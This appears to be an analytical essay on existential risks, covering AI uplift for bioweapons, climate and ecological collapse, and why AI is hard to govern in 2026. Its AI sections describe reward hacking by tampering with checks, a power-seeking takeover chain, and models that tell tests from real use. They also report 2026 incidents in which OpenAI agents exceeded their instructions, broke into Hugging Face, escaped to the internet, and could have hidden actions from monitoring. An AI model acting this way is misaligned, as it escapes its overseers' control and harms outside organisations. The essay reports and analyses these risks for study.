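The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of members, a great deal of money and some trained scientists. Between 1990 and 1995 it repeatedly tried to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax. No one is known to have died from these attempts. In one case it used a strain of anthrax that was too weak to cause disease. The cult was more successful with chemical weapons, and in March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people.

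Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members for their 2011 study of the cult. They concluded that it struggled partly because written instructions leave out much of the practical skill that scientists learn by working with others. Secrecy made this worse, since the leaders chose staff for loyalty and could not openly ask outside experts for help.

Aum's failure is good evidence that intent and money are not enough, but it is only one case, and a better-run group might have done more. The anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001 killed five people, and the FBI concluded that the sender was an army laboratory scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines. If the FBI was right, one person with expertise and access did more harm with a biological agent than a rich organisation without them. An AI system that supplied some of the missing expertise might therefore remove an important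 obstacle.

### Does AI lower the barrier?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the most direct test, which took place in a laboratory between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use AI language models, and the other had only the internet. Both groups attempted tasks that together represented the work of making a virus.

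The researchers mainly wanted to know how many people could complete the core series. Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily have arisen by chance. This suggests that mid-2025 models did not turn ordinary beginners into capable virologists.

The trial does not rule out a smaller effect, because so few people in either group succeeded. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points in favour of the internet group to six in favour of the AI group. A six-point gain would nearly double the success rate. The AI group also did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it. When the researchers combined the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4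 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit.

The result may also not apply to other people or newer models. A trained biologist might ask better questions than a beginner and recognise bad advice. But the trial left out obstacles that a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials without arousing suspicion, including synthetic DNA from companies that screen orders.

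Tests of written work have given more worrying results. Non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) from Britain's AI Security Institute. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. Other developers took similar precautions that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (February 2026).

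These findings are compatible with the trial. A beginner may produce a much better plan with AI and still contaminate the samples or fail to notice that an experiment has gone wrong. Developers also issue warnings as a precaution, without proof that a model is dangerous, and they have commercial reasons both to play down risks and to advertise their products' capabilities. The evidence from 2025 suggests that AI had reduced the barrier of knowledge more than the barrier of practical skill. That could change if newer models can guide people through laboratory work as well as they can explain it, and a trial of mid-2025 models cannot show whether they can.

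## Can ecological damage threaten humanity's survival?

Ecological damage already kills people and will almost certainly do great harm. It might also bring down civilisation, though nobody has shown in detail how. There is very little evidence that it could kill everyone directly. Unlike a nuclear or biological attack, it is a by-product of ordinary activities such as farming, heating and transport, so stopping it requires almost every government to cooperate.

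Evidence of great harm does not establish a threat to civilisation. In 2014 the WHO projected that climate change would cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from heat, malnutrition, malaria and diarrhoea. At that rate, 25 million people would die in a century. Bostrom's threshold for civilisational devastation is the death of 15% of the world's population, which is about 1.2 billion people, or nearly 50 times as many. The WHO's projection is probably too low because it left out wars, economic crises and many diseases, but these would have to kill more than a billion people over the century to reach Bostrom's threshold.

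### How much the climate could warm

Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, considers a value between 2.5°C and 4°C likely. Each doubling adds roughly the same amount of warming, so for a sensitivity S and a concentration C in parts per million (ppm),

warming ≈ S × log₂(C / 278)

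where 278 ppm is the level before industrialisation.

The sensitivity is uncertain because of feedbacks, which are effects of warming that cause more warming or less. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas. Without feedbacks, a doubling of CO2 would warm the Earth by about 1.2°C. If each degree of warming causes a further f degrees, the total is

1.2 × (1 + f + f² + …) = 1.2 / (1 − f)

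When the feedback factor f is 0.6, climate sensitivity is 3°C. An f of 0.4 would give 2°C, and an f of 0.8 would give 6°C. Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker used this asymmetry in 2007 to explain why scientists found very high sensitivities hard to rule out. Evidence from past climates has since made such values look less likely.

The world has already warmed by about 1.4°C, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published new projections for 2100 in October 2026, which appear in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026):

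| Assumption | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Current policies continue | 2.8°C |
| Countries carry out their climate pledges | 2.6°C |
| They also meet their net-zero targets | 2.1°C |

UNEP considers it too late to keep warming below 1.5°C, the lower of the two limits in the 2015 Paris Agreement. In its best remaining scenario, warming peaks at 1.7°C to 1.8°C around mid-century. That would require emissions to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but current pledges would cut them by only 11% to 15%, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

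Emissions may be close to their peak. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a 0.4% fall in fossil CO2 this year, to 38.2 billion tonnes, partly because the Iran conflict disrupted oil supplies. Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives the projection's uncertainty range as a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise. But total CO2 emissions, which include those from deforestation and other changes in land use, are projected to rise this year from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes.

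### Tipping points and the extreme tail

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change keeps itself going. As the Greenland ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into warmer air, which melts it faster. David Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated in 2022 that Greenland's tipping point probably lies near 1.5°C of global warming and that the Amazon rainforest might start to die back at around 3.5°C. They expected the Amazon to change within about a century, but they expected Greenland's ice to take thousands of years to disappear. A tipping point can therefore commit the world to irreversible damage while leaving people a long time to adapt.

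The most alarming possibility is the loss of stratocumulus, the low sheets of cloud that reflect sunlight over much of the subtropical ocean. The cloud tops lose heat to space, and the cooled air sinks, stirring up moisture from the sea that sustains the clouds. Extra greenhouse gases slow this heat loss. In a 2019 simulation by Tapio Schneider and colleagues, the clouds broke up at about 1,300 ppm of CO2, which added roughly 8°C to global warming. They did not re-form until CO2 had fallen far below that level.

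The table applies the formula to three concentrations and then adds Schneider's 8°C:

| CO2 level | Sensitivity 2.5°C | Sensitivity 3°C | Sensitivity 4°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 428 ppm (2026) | 1.6°C | 1.9°C | 2.5°C |
| 556 ppm (doubled) | 2.5°C | 3°C | 4°C |
| 1,300 ppm | 5.6°C | 6.7°C | 8.9°C |
| 1,300 ppm, clouds break up | 13.6°C | 14.7°C | 16.9°C |

These are eventual temperatures from CO2 alone, and the formula becomes less reliable in very hot climates. Schneider and colleagues simulated a small patch of cloud and represented the rest of the climate crudely, so the threshold could be well above or below 1,300 ppm. At about 2.5 ppm a year, close to the recent rate of increase, CO2 would take some 350 years to reach that level. A cloud collapse is therefore unlikely this century, but the risk of a later one is a good reason not to assume that warming will stop at 2.8°C in 2100.

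### Could climate change end humanity?

Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill conclude that the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low. MacAskill drew on research by John Halstead, who examined the question at length in 2022. One reason is that warming would leave some regions habitable. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that about 7°C of warming would make a few places too hot and humid for people to survive outdoors without cooling. At 11°C or 12°C, such conditions would spread to the areas where most people now live, but colder regions would remain habitable. The Earth was also more than 10°C warmer about 50 million years ago, and mammals flourished.

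Those mammals did not depend on farms, however, and their climate had warmed far more slowly. MacAskill wrote in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that even 15°C of warming would not exceed the lethal limit for crops in most regions. But crops can survive and still produce too little food for eight billion people, so his argument is much better evidence against extinction than against mass famine.

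*Climate Endgame* (2022), by Luke Kemp and colleagues, argues that scientists have studied the worst cases of climate change far too little, especially warming above 3°C. Kemp and his colleagues worry less about heat killing everyone than about famine, extreme weather, disease and conflict reinforcing one another. In one high-emissions scenario, about two billion people would live in extremely hot areas by 2070, compared with about 30 million today. These areas would include seven laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens and parts of two nuclear powers.

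Kemp could be right that researchers have neglected these cases even if Ord is right that direct extinction is very unlikely. The important disagreement is over how likely chains of events are when nobody has modelled them well. A lack of research justifies wider uncertainty, but it is not itself evidence that the danger is large.

### Planetary boundaries

Climate is only one of the systems that people depend on. In 2009 Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed nine "planetary boundaries", limits within which they thought humanity could safely operate. They based these limits on conditions in the Holocene, the stable period of roughly 11,700 years in which farming and cities developed. One of their limits for climate change was 350 ppm of CO2, which the world had already passed in the late 1980s.

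According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), humanity has now crossed seven of the nine boundaries (PIK's *Planetary Health Check* (2026)). Sangomla (2026), in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, gives the details:

| Zone | Boundaries |
|---|---|
| High risk | Climate change, loss of biosphere integrity, nitrogen and phosphorus pollution, synthetic chemicals and plastics |
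| Increasing risk | Land use, fresh water, ocean acidification |
| Not breached | Ozone depletion, aerosols |

NDTV's *Earth Has Breached 7 Of 9 Planetary Boundaries, Scientists Warn* (2026) points out that crossing a boundary does not lead to immediate disaster. Ted Nordhaus, Michael Shellenberger and Linus Blomqvist argued in 2012 that six of the nine boundaries, including land use, fresh water and biodiversity, have no known planetary threshold. Too much fertiliser can kill the fish in one bay without affecting another continent, and using less could mean less food. Defenders reply that they set the boundaries cautiously and never claimed that each one marks such a threshold. That is a fair defence of the boundaries as warnings, but it means that the count of seven breached boundaries does not measure how close humanity is to collapse.

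### Is the loss of species an existential danger?

People depend on other species for food, clean water and fertile soil, but losing many species would not necessarily remove these benefits. Marcelo Aizen and colleagues estimated in 2009 that if all animal pollination stopped, total crop production would fall by only 3% to 8%, because wheat, rice and maize do not need insects. Many fruits, nuts and vegetables do, so diets would worsen and some farmers would be ruined.

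Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza reviewed the evidence in 2018 and found growing scepticism that biodiversity loss threatens human existence. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, they argued that civilisation would survive unless something as unlikely as a 90% loss of biodiversity occurred. They were more concerned about climate change, fresh water and ocean acidification, where feedbacks and long delays could produce surprises.

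ÓhÉigeartaigh also finds no direct path to extinction in the economist Partha Dasgupta's 2021 review of how societies depend on nature, though Dasgupta expected substantial harm worldwide. Some researchers have linked hormone-disrupting chemicals to falling fertility. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers it premature to call the chemicals an extinction threat but wants more research. Ord worries most that environmental damage might create dangers nobody has yet identified, a possibility that is hard to refute or to put a probability on.

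### Food, conflict and weaker defences

Ecological damage could make other disasters more likely or more deadly. In 2010 a heatwave ruined much of Russia's wheat crop. Russia banned grain exports, and world prices rose sharply. If harvests failed in several major farming regions in the same year, more governments might ban exports. Countries that import their food could then face famine even if the world still had enough.

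The link to war is less clear. In a 2019 study led by Katharine Mach, 11 experts agreed that climate had affected armed conflict within countries, but they thought poverty, weak governments and a history of violence had mattered much more. They expected climate's influence to grow as the world warmed. Because the study covered conflict within countries, it provides little evidence about war between nuclear powers.

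Ecological damage could also leave a society less able to cope with the next shock. A government already paying for flood defences and refugee housing has less money for vaccines, and its neighbours may be too short of food to help.

Even a small effect of climate change on other risks could matter more than its direct danger. Ord put the existential risk over a century at 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 6 from all causes. If climate change raised that total by 1% of its value, it would add 1 in 600. However, most of Ord's total comes from AI and engineered pandemics, which have no obvious connection with climate change. If climate change affected only the risk from nuclear war, which Ord put at 1 in 1,000, it would have to double that risk to match its direct danger.

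### Why countries leave the cost to others

Bostrom would class climate change as a mild relative of his Type-2b vulnerability, in which many actors each do a little damage. Imagine 100 equal countries. Any of them can cut its emissions at a cost of 1, and the cut produces benefits worth 3, spread equally over the world. The country that pays gets back only 0.03, so it loses 0.97. The table shows its net gain when different numbers of other countries pay:

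| Other countries paying | This country pays | This country does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.97 | 0 |
| 33 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 99 | 2.00 | 2.97 |

If every country pays, each gains 2. But each country is better off by 0.97 if it refuses, whatever the others do, so none pays and none gains. If 34 countries agreed to pay together, each would gain slightly, but each of the 66 outsiders would gain far more.

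Real countries are not equal, which helps a little. China produces 32% of fossil CO2 emissions, so its decisions affect the climate far more than those of a small state. Cutting emissions can also bring local benefits, such as cleaner air and cheaper electricity. If these were worth more than 0.97 to the country in the example, it would cut emissions without a treaty. This is already happening to some extent. The Global Carbon Project finds that wind and solar power and electric vehicles are meeting two-thirds of the growth in energy demand, and that half of the emissions they avoid are in China. But coal emissions are still rising, and India's fossil emissions are set to grow by 4.4% this year.

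### Why the ozone treaty worked

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The main cause was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which every country eventually joined. They have since phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. In 2022 UN scientists expected the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

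The United States had a strong reason to cut CFCs even if no other country did. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, cites an American government estimate that acting alone would bring the country benefits worth more than 60 times the cost, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. In the free-rider example, the country that pays gets back only 3% of the cost.

| | Ozone layer | Climate |
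|---|---|---|
| Main source | Products of a few chemical companies | Most energy use, farming and deforestation |
| Alternatives | Available within years for most uses | Cheap for electricity, harder for cement and aviation |
| Countries that stay out | Members restrict trade in the chemicals with them | No penalty under the Paris Agreement |
| Poorer countries | Had extra time, and a fund pays their additional costs | Still disagree with richer countries over money |
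| Decisions | A two-thirds majority can tighten existing controls | Consensus |

The ozone treaty also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Enforcement was easier than it would be for CO2 because almost any new production of that CFC was illegal, whereas CO2 in the air could have come from a permitted power station.

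### The climate agreements

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding targets, but only for richer countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011 when it was on course to miss its target. The Paris Agreement let every country choose its own pledge. Almost every country joined as a result, but nobody can force a government to keep its pledge or stay in the agreement. The United States has now left for the second time. UNEP removed the American pledge from its calculations, which made the gap between the world's pledges and its policies look smaller even though little had improved.

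The latest UN climate talks, COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026, two days late and without an overall agreement. The EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected the hosts' proposed "Antalya pact", partly because it lacked a clear commitment on fossil fuels (Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026)). The draft mentioned carbon capture and storage, which opponents feared could justify further fossil fuel production, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026).

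Participants disagree about who was to blame. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *‘Antalya pact’ at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, accuse the EU of threatening to walk out and say that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its flaws. Sources in the Turkish presidency said that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels but the EU then objected to provisions on trade (Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*). An Indian think tank reported that Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to a separate decision about cutting emissions (Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026)). Under a consensus rule, any of these objections could block a decision.

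The other main dispute was over money. Countries had agreed in 2025 to triple funding for adaptation by 2035, but in Antalya they could not agree on the starting figure. The UN's Adaptation Fund received pledges of about $50 million, but it needs an average of $300 million a year to meet its target of $1.2 billion for 2026 to 2029.

The talks partly succeeded. Delegates settled 36 agenda items, and about 80 countries signed a voluntary pledge to meet 35% of the world's final energy demand with electricity by 2035. Such pledges may work where clean technology is already cheap, but they are much weaker where a country would have to give up valuable oil or coal for the benefit of others.

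### Solar geoengineering reverses the problem

Cooling the planet artificially might be cheap enough for one country to do alone. When Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991, it put sulphur into the upper atmosphere, creating a haze that reflected sunlight and cooled the world by about 0.5°C for a year or so. Aircraft could spread similar particles. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that a modest programme would cost a little over $2 billion a year in its first 15 years, which many governments could afford.

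Suppose one of the 100 countries can cool the planet at a cost of 1 and gains 2 from doing so. It will act whatever the others think. If the change in rainfall costs each of the other 99 countries 0.1, the world loses 8.9 overall. Wagner and the economist Martin Weitzman call this a "free-driver" problem. Cutting emissions requires persuading enough countries to act, whereas the difficulty with geoengineering is stopping one country from doing too much.

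A small state could not easily carry out solar geoengineering alone. It would need special aircraft and years of uninterrupted flights, which stronger countries could stop. A major power would be much harder to restrain, and if a drought followed, its neighbours might blame the programme whether or not it was responsible. In 2024 the UN Environment Assembly could not agree even on a proposal to set up an expert group on the subject.

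Geoengineering with aircraft that spray reflective particles into the stratosphere could save many lives if warming turned out much worse than expected. But it would not stop CO2 from acidifying the oceans, and the particles would need constant replacement because they fall out of the air within a year or two. If the flights stopped, most of the warming they had masked would return within a decade or two. In 2013, Seth Baum and colleagues described how a war or pandemic might stop the flights, so that survivors would face rapid warming while they were trying to recover.

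## Why is artificial intelligence hard to govern?

AI can change a great deal within months, whereas climate change builds up over decades and scientists can predict much of it. Developers often discover what an AI system can do only after they have built it, and a finished system is easy to copy. Governments do have one good point of control, the specialised chips needed in enormous numbers to train the most advanced systems. But being hard to govern does not by itself make AI a threat to humanity's survival, so the routes from AI to existential catastrophe need a separate look.

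### Losing control of systems with unintended aims

Developers train an AI model rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. They start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training process changes the weights until the model scores well on chosen tasks. A high score does not prove that the model learned what the developers intended. If they reward a model whenever a program it writes passes a set of checks, it may learn to write good programs or to tamper with the checks.

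An "aim" in this sense is just a result that the system's actions tend to bring about. It could lead to catastrophe as follows:

1. A very capable system learns an aim that its developers did not intend.
2. The system behaves well in tests, so the developers release it.
3. It acquires money, computing power or copies of itself, which are useful for almost any aim.
4. People try to stop it and fail, and humanity permanently loses control of its future.

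In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put numbers on a similar chain, with a deadline of 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans and acts strategically at a high level | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
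| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | 5% |

Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10%. The most contested steps are the third, on how hard safe systems are to build, and the fifth, on whether people could recover control. Setting both at 80% gives a total of 21%, while setting both at 5% gives less than 0.1%. Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make a danger look too small, since a catastrophe might happen in a way that skips one of them.

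### A century of inventions in a decade

AI might also contribute to a catastrophe while doing exactly what people ask. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Some of the inventions could be weapons that arrive before anyone has a defence against them.

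The argument rests on growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the computing power used to train leading models had been growing about 4.5 times a year. Better algorithms added another factor of three, and improvements after training, such as better tools and prompts, added roughly another three. Multiplied together, these factors give growth of about 40 times a year, which MacAskill and Moorhouse describe as "more than 30x". If AI's contribution to research started at 1% of the human total and grew thirtyfold each year, it would reach nine times the human total after two years.

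To show what this might feel like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into a decade. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Laws would fall behind too. If a government needed three years to recognise a new danger and pass a law, 30 years' worth of inventions would arrive in the meantime at ten times the usual pace.

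How much new technology would come from more thinking is disputed. Thirty times as much effective computing power does not necessarily produce thirty times as many discoveries, and someone still has to grow the cells or build the prototype. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be slower in fields that need expensive experiments, such as drug development. AI could also speed up the development of defences. But if weapons depended mostly on design, and defences on factories, clinical trials and public consent, the weapons might come first.

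### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe without a sudden takeover or a new weapon. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour.

Suppose AI becomes cheaper and better than people at almost all work. Firms that keep human staff lose business to firms that don't, so most people lose their wages. They have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what they want. A government that collects its taxes from AI companies depends less on its citizens and may listen to them less. Companies can then use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes the change harder to reverse.

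If AI replaced most human work, people might remain well off through benefits or shares but have little say over what the economy does. In a worse outcome, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy until they could not afford basic necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models the worse outcome and concludes that much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and ensuring people's needs are met. A guaranteed income could prevent starvation, but it would not restore the influence people had when employers and governments needed their work.

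Researchers disagree about whether people would let this continue while they still had votes, property and control of the police. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose power. Voters might interrupt that progress. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, and voters passed more than 40 measures restricting data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Kulveit and colleagues would reply that such resistance will weaken as people lose economic power. The elections show that people can notice and object early on, but not whether their objections would still work later.

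### Copies, hidden abilities and unreliable tests

Artificial intelligence is hard to govern partly because a model's weights can be copied. Stealing enriched uranium leaves the owner with less of it, but a thief can copy weights and leave the original in place, so the company may not notice. Some developers publish their weights, and after that nobody can recall the copies or stop users from removing the safeguards.

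Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best of these "open-weight" models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. A safety rule that bound only the leading closed developers might therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only a few months. The gap varies by skill, and in October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for hacking. Developers can tune models to well-known tests, so the real gaps may be longer than the scores suggest.

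An AI model can become more capable after training. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an informal estimate from Anthropic that improvements after training are equivalent to a threefold gain in efficiency each year. A model that a regulator approves in January may be much more capable by December, even if the company has only given it better tools.

Testing can miss rare failures. If a model behaves safely in n independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be about one in 1,000, which would mean about 1,000 failures if people used the model a million times.

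That calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A model that behaved well only in situations that looked like tests could pass any number of them.

### Rivalry and the pace of law

A developer that stops to fix a problem gives its rivals time to catch up. In Epoch AI's May figures, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored within about three points of one another, less than the uncertainty in the scores. Open models trailed the leaders by about eight points on average. Each of the three companies would expect to lose its place if it paused for long, even if all three would prefer a slower race. Bostrom classes this kind of race as a Type-2a vulnerability.

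Legislators also face what GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) calls an "evidence dilemma". A law passed too early may entrench rules that do not work, while a delay may leave society exposed. This is Collingridge's dilemma with less time to learn. The Soviet Union had more than a decade to learn about the RBMK reactor, while a leading AI model may be out of date within a year.

### What AI agents did in 2026

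AI agents are systems that can take a series of actions, such as browsing websites and running programs, with little supervision. In July, during a test, a large number of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Over the summer, other OpenAI agents went beyond their instructions while searching American government websites, though they do not appear to have disclosed any non-public information, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

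In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that by late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had also found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

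These cases are strong evidence that current controls are inadequate. Agents went beyond their instructions and got past barriers at one of the world's richest AI companies, and it took months to find out how many outsiders they had affected.

These incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. METR's investigation of the July attack concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test's scoring system worked. Nobody has shown that the agents were trying to take power from people, or that they could have survived a determined effort to shut them down. In Carlsmith's chain, the incidents make it more plausible that safe systems are hard to build, but they are little evidence of whether humanity could regain control. Success in containing today's agents is also weak evidence that people could contain systems that are much better at avoiding detection.

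### Chips as a point of control

New York's new AI law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A chip performing 400 trillion useful operations a second would need nearly 8,000 years to reach that threshold, while a data centre with 100,000 such chips would need about a month. Such a data centre would use as much electricity as a small city, so it would be difficult to hide.

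The supply chain also depends on a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print their finest features. Governments can therefore restrict who buys the chips and ask where the chips are, much as they track uranium enrichment equipment.

But the number of chips needed for a given ability keeps falling, far faster than the amount of uranium needed for a bomb ever has. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, then after three years about 3,700 chips could do what once took 100,000.

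A fixed threshold for training compute can already miss capable models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. It scored about the same as xAI's Grok 4, which took perhaps 5 × 10²⁶, though Epoch AI labels that figure speculative. The New York threshold would cover Grok 4 but not Kimi K2.5. Running a finished model also takes far less computing power than training it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

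Chip controls also depend on governments wanting to enforce them. The United States restricts sales to China mainly to keep its lead, rather than to make AI safer. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its advanced H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the following May officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, a loophole that American officials addressed only on 16 November. A week later they blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

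### The rules in December 2026

Some governments now have legal powers over advanced AI, but most of the arrangements rely on companies to describe their own risks or to restrain themselves:

| Measure | Legally binding? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Relies heavily on what companies declare |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Companies design their own safety practices |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | Misses capable models below the computing threshold |
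| White House accord | No | No formal enforcement |
| US–China dialogue | No | No agreed limits on development |
| Company pauses | No | Each company decides when to stop and restart |

The European Union has the strongest powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, fine the companies and take models off the market. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had, how these affected Europe and what the companies have changed. An open letter from campaigners and researchers urged the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims instead of trusting them.

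The United States has no comprehensive federal law on advanced AI, so states have acted first. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*. New York will require developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases. At the current pace, freely available models will match today's leading models before the first Illinois audit.

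Congress may do more now that Democrats have won both chambers. Lau and colleagues report that one bill under revision would add audits of AI systems that help build new AI. But President Trump, who remains in office until January 2029, prefers what he calls "self-policing". On 29 September he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board.

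On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed that the companies would hire auditors by the end of the year and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outside auditors could be a real improvement if they can see everything and publish what they find, but the accord provides no penalty for a company that ignores them.

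In September the American and Chinese governments agreed to discuss the risks of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he also expected them to share methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). When the two presidents met in Shenzhen nine days later, Xi Jinping called for coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump opposed global regulation, and the Chinese account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it would not slow the AI race.

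Companies have also restrained themselves for short periods, and the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown. OpenAI stopped developing its models twice between July and September. The second pause ended on 1 October, less than a week after OpenAI announced it. The company used the time to cut off internet access and search for flaws in its defences, so even a short pause can be useful. But OpenAI set its own conditions for restarting, and its rivals had no duty to wait.

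### The view that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society just as slowly, since inventing a method, turning it into useful products and persuading people to adopt them all take time.

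They also deny that an intelligent system would automatically be powerful. People can limit what AI has access to, monitor it, build in fail-safes and use other AI systems for defence. A system that pursued its orders recklessly would probably fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

This is a strong objection to gradual disempowerment, which requires AI to displace people throughout the economy. It also weakens the idea of a century of progress in a decade, because hospitals, factories and regulators would still have to test and adopt each invention. It applies less to an accident inside an AI company. The September incident involved a research model, so it did not depend on how quickly everyone else adopts AI.

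The agent incidents are also relevant to the claim that ordinary security measures will keep people in control. OpenAI already used restricted environments and monitoring, but both had serious gaps. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that a configuration error is an ordinary fault with an ordinary remedy. But the incidents give reason to doubt that companies will withhold access until a system has proved reliable.

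Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, makes the narrower argument that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, partly because they learn too little about the physical world from text. A 2026 result suggests that this weakness is shrinking. On an Epoch AI test of reasoning about furniture assembly, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. But the test used only 60 photographs of three pieces of furniture, and the models did not have to assemble anything. LeCun could still be right that human-level intelligence needs a different kind of system, but that would not make language models safe, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need human-level intelligence in every field.

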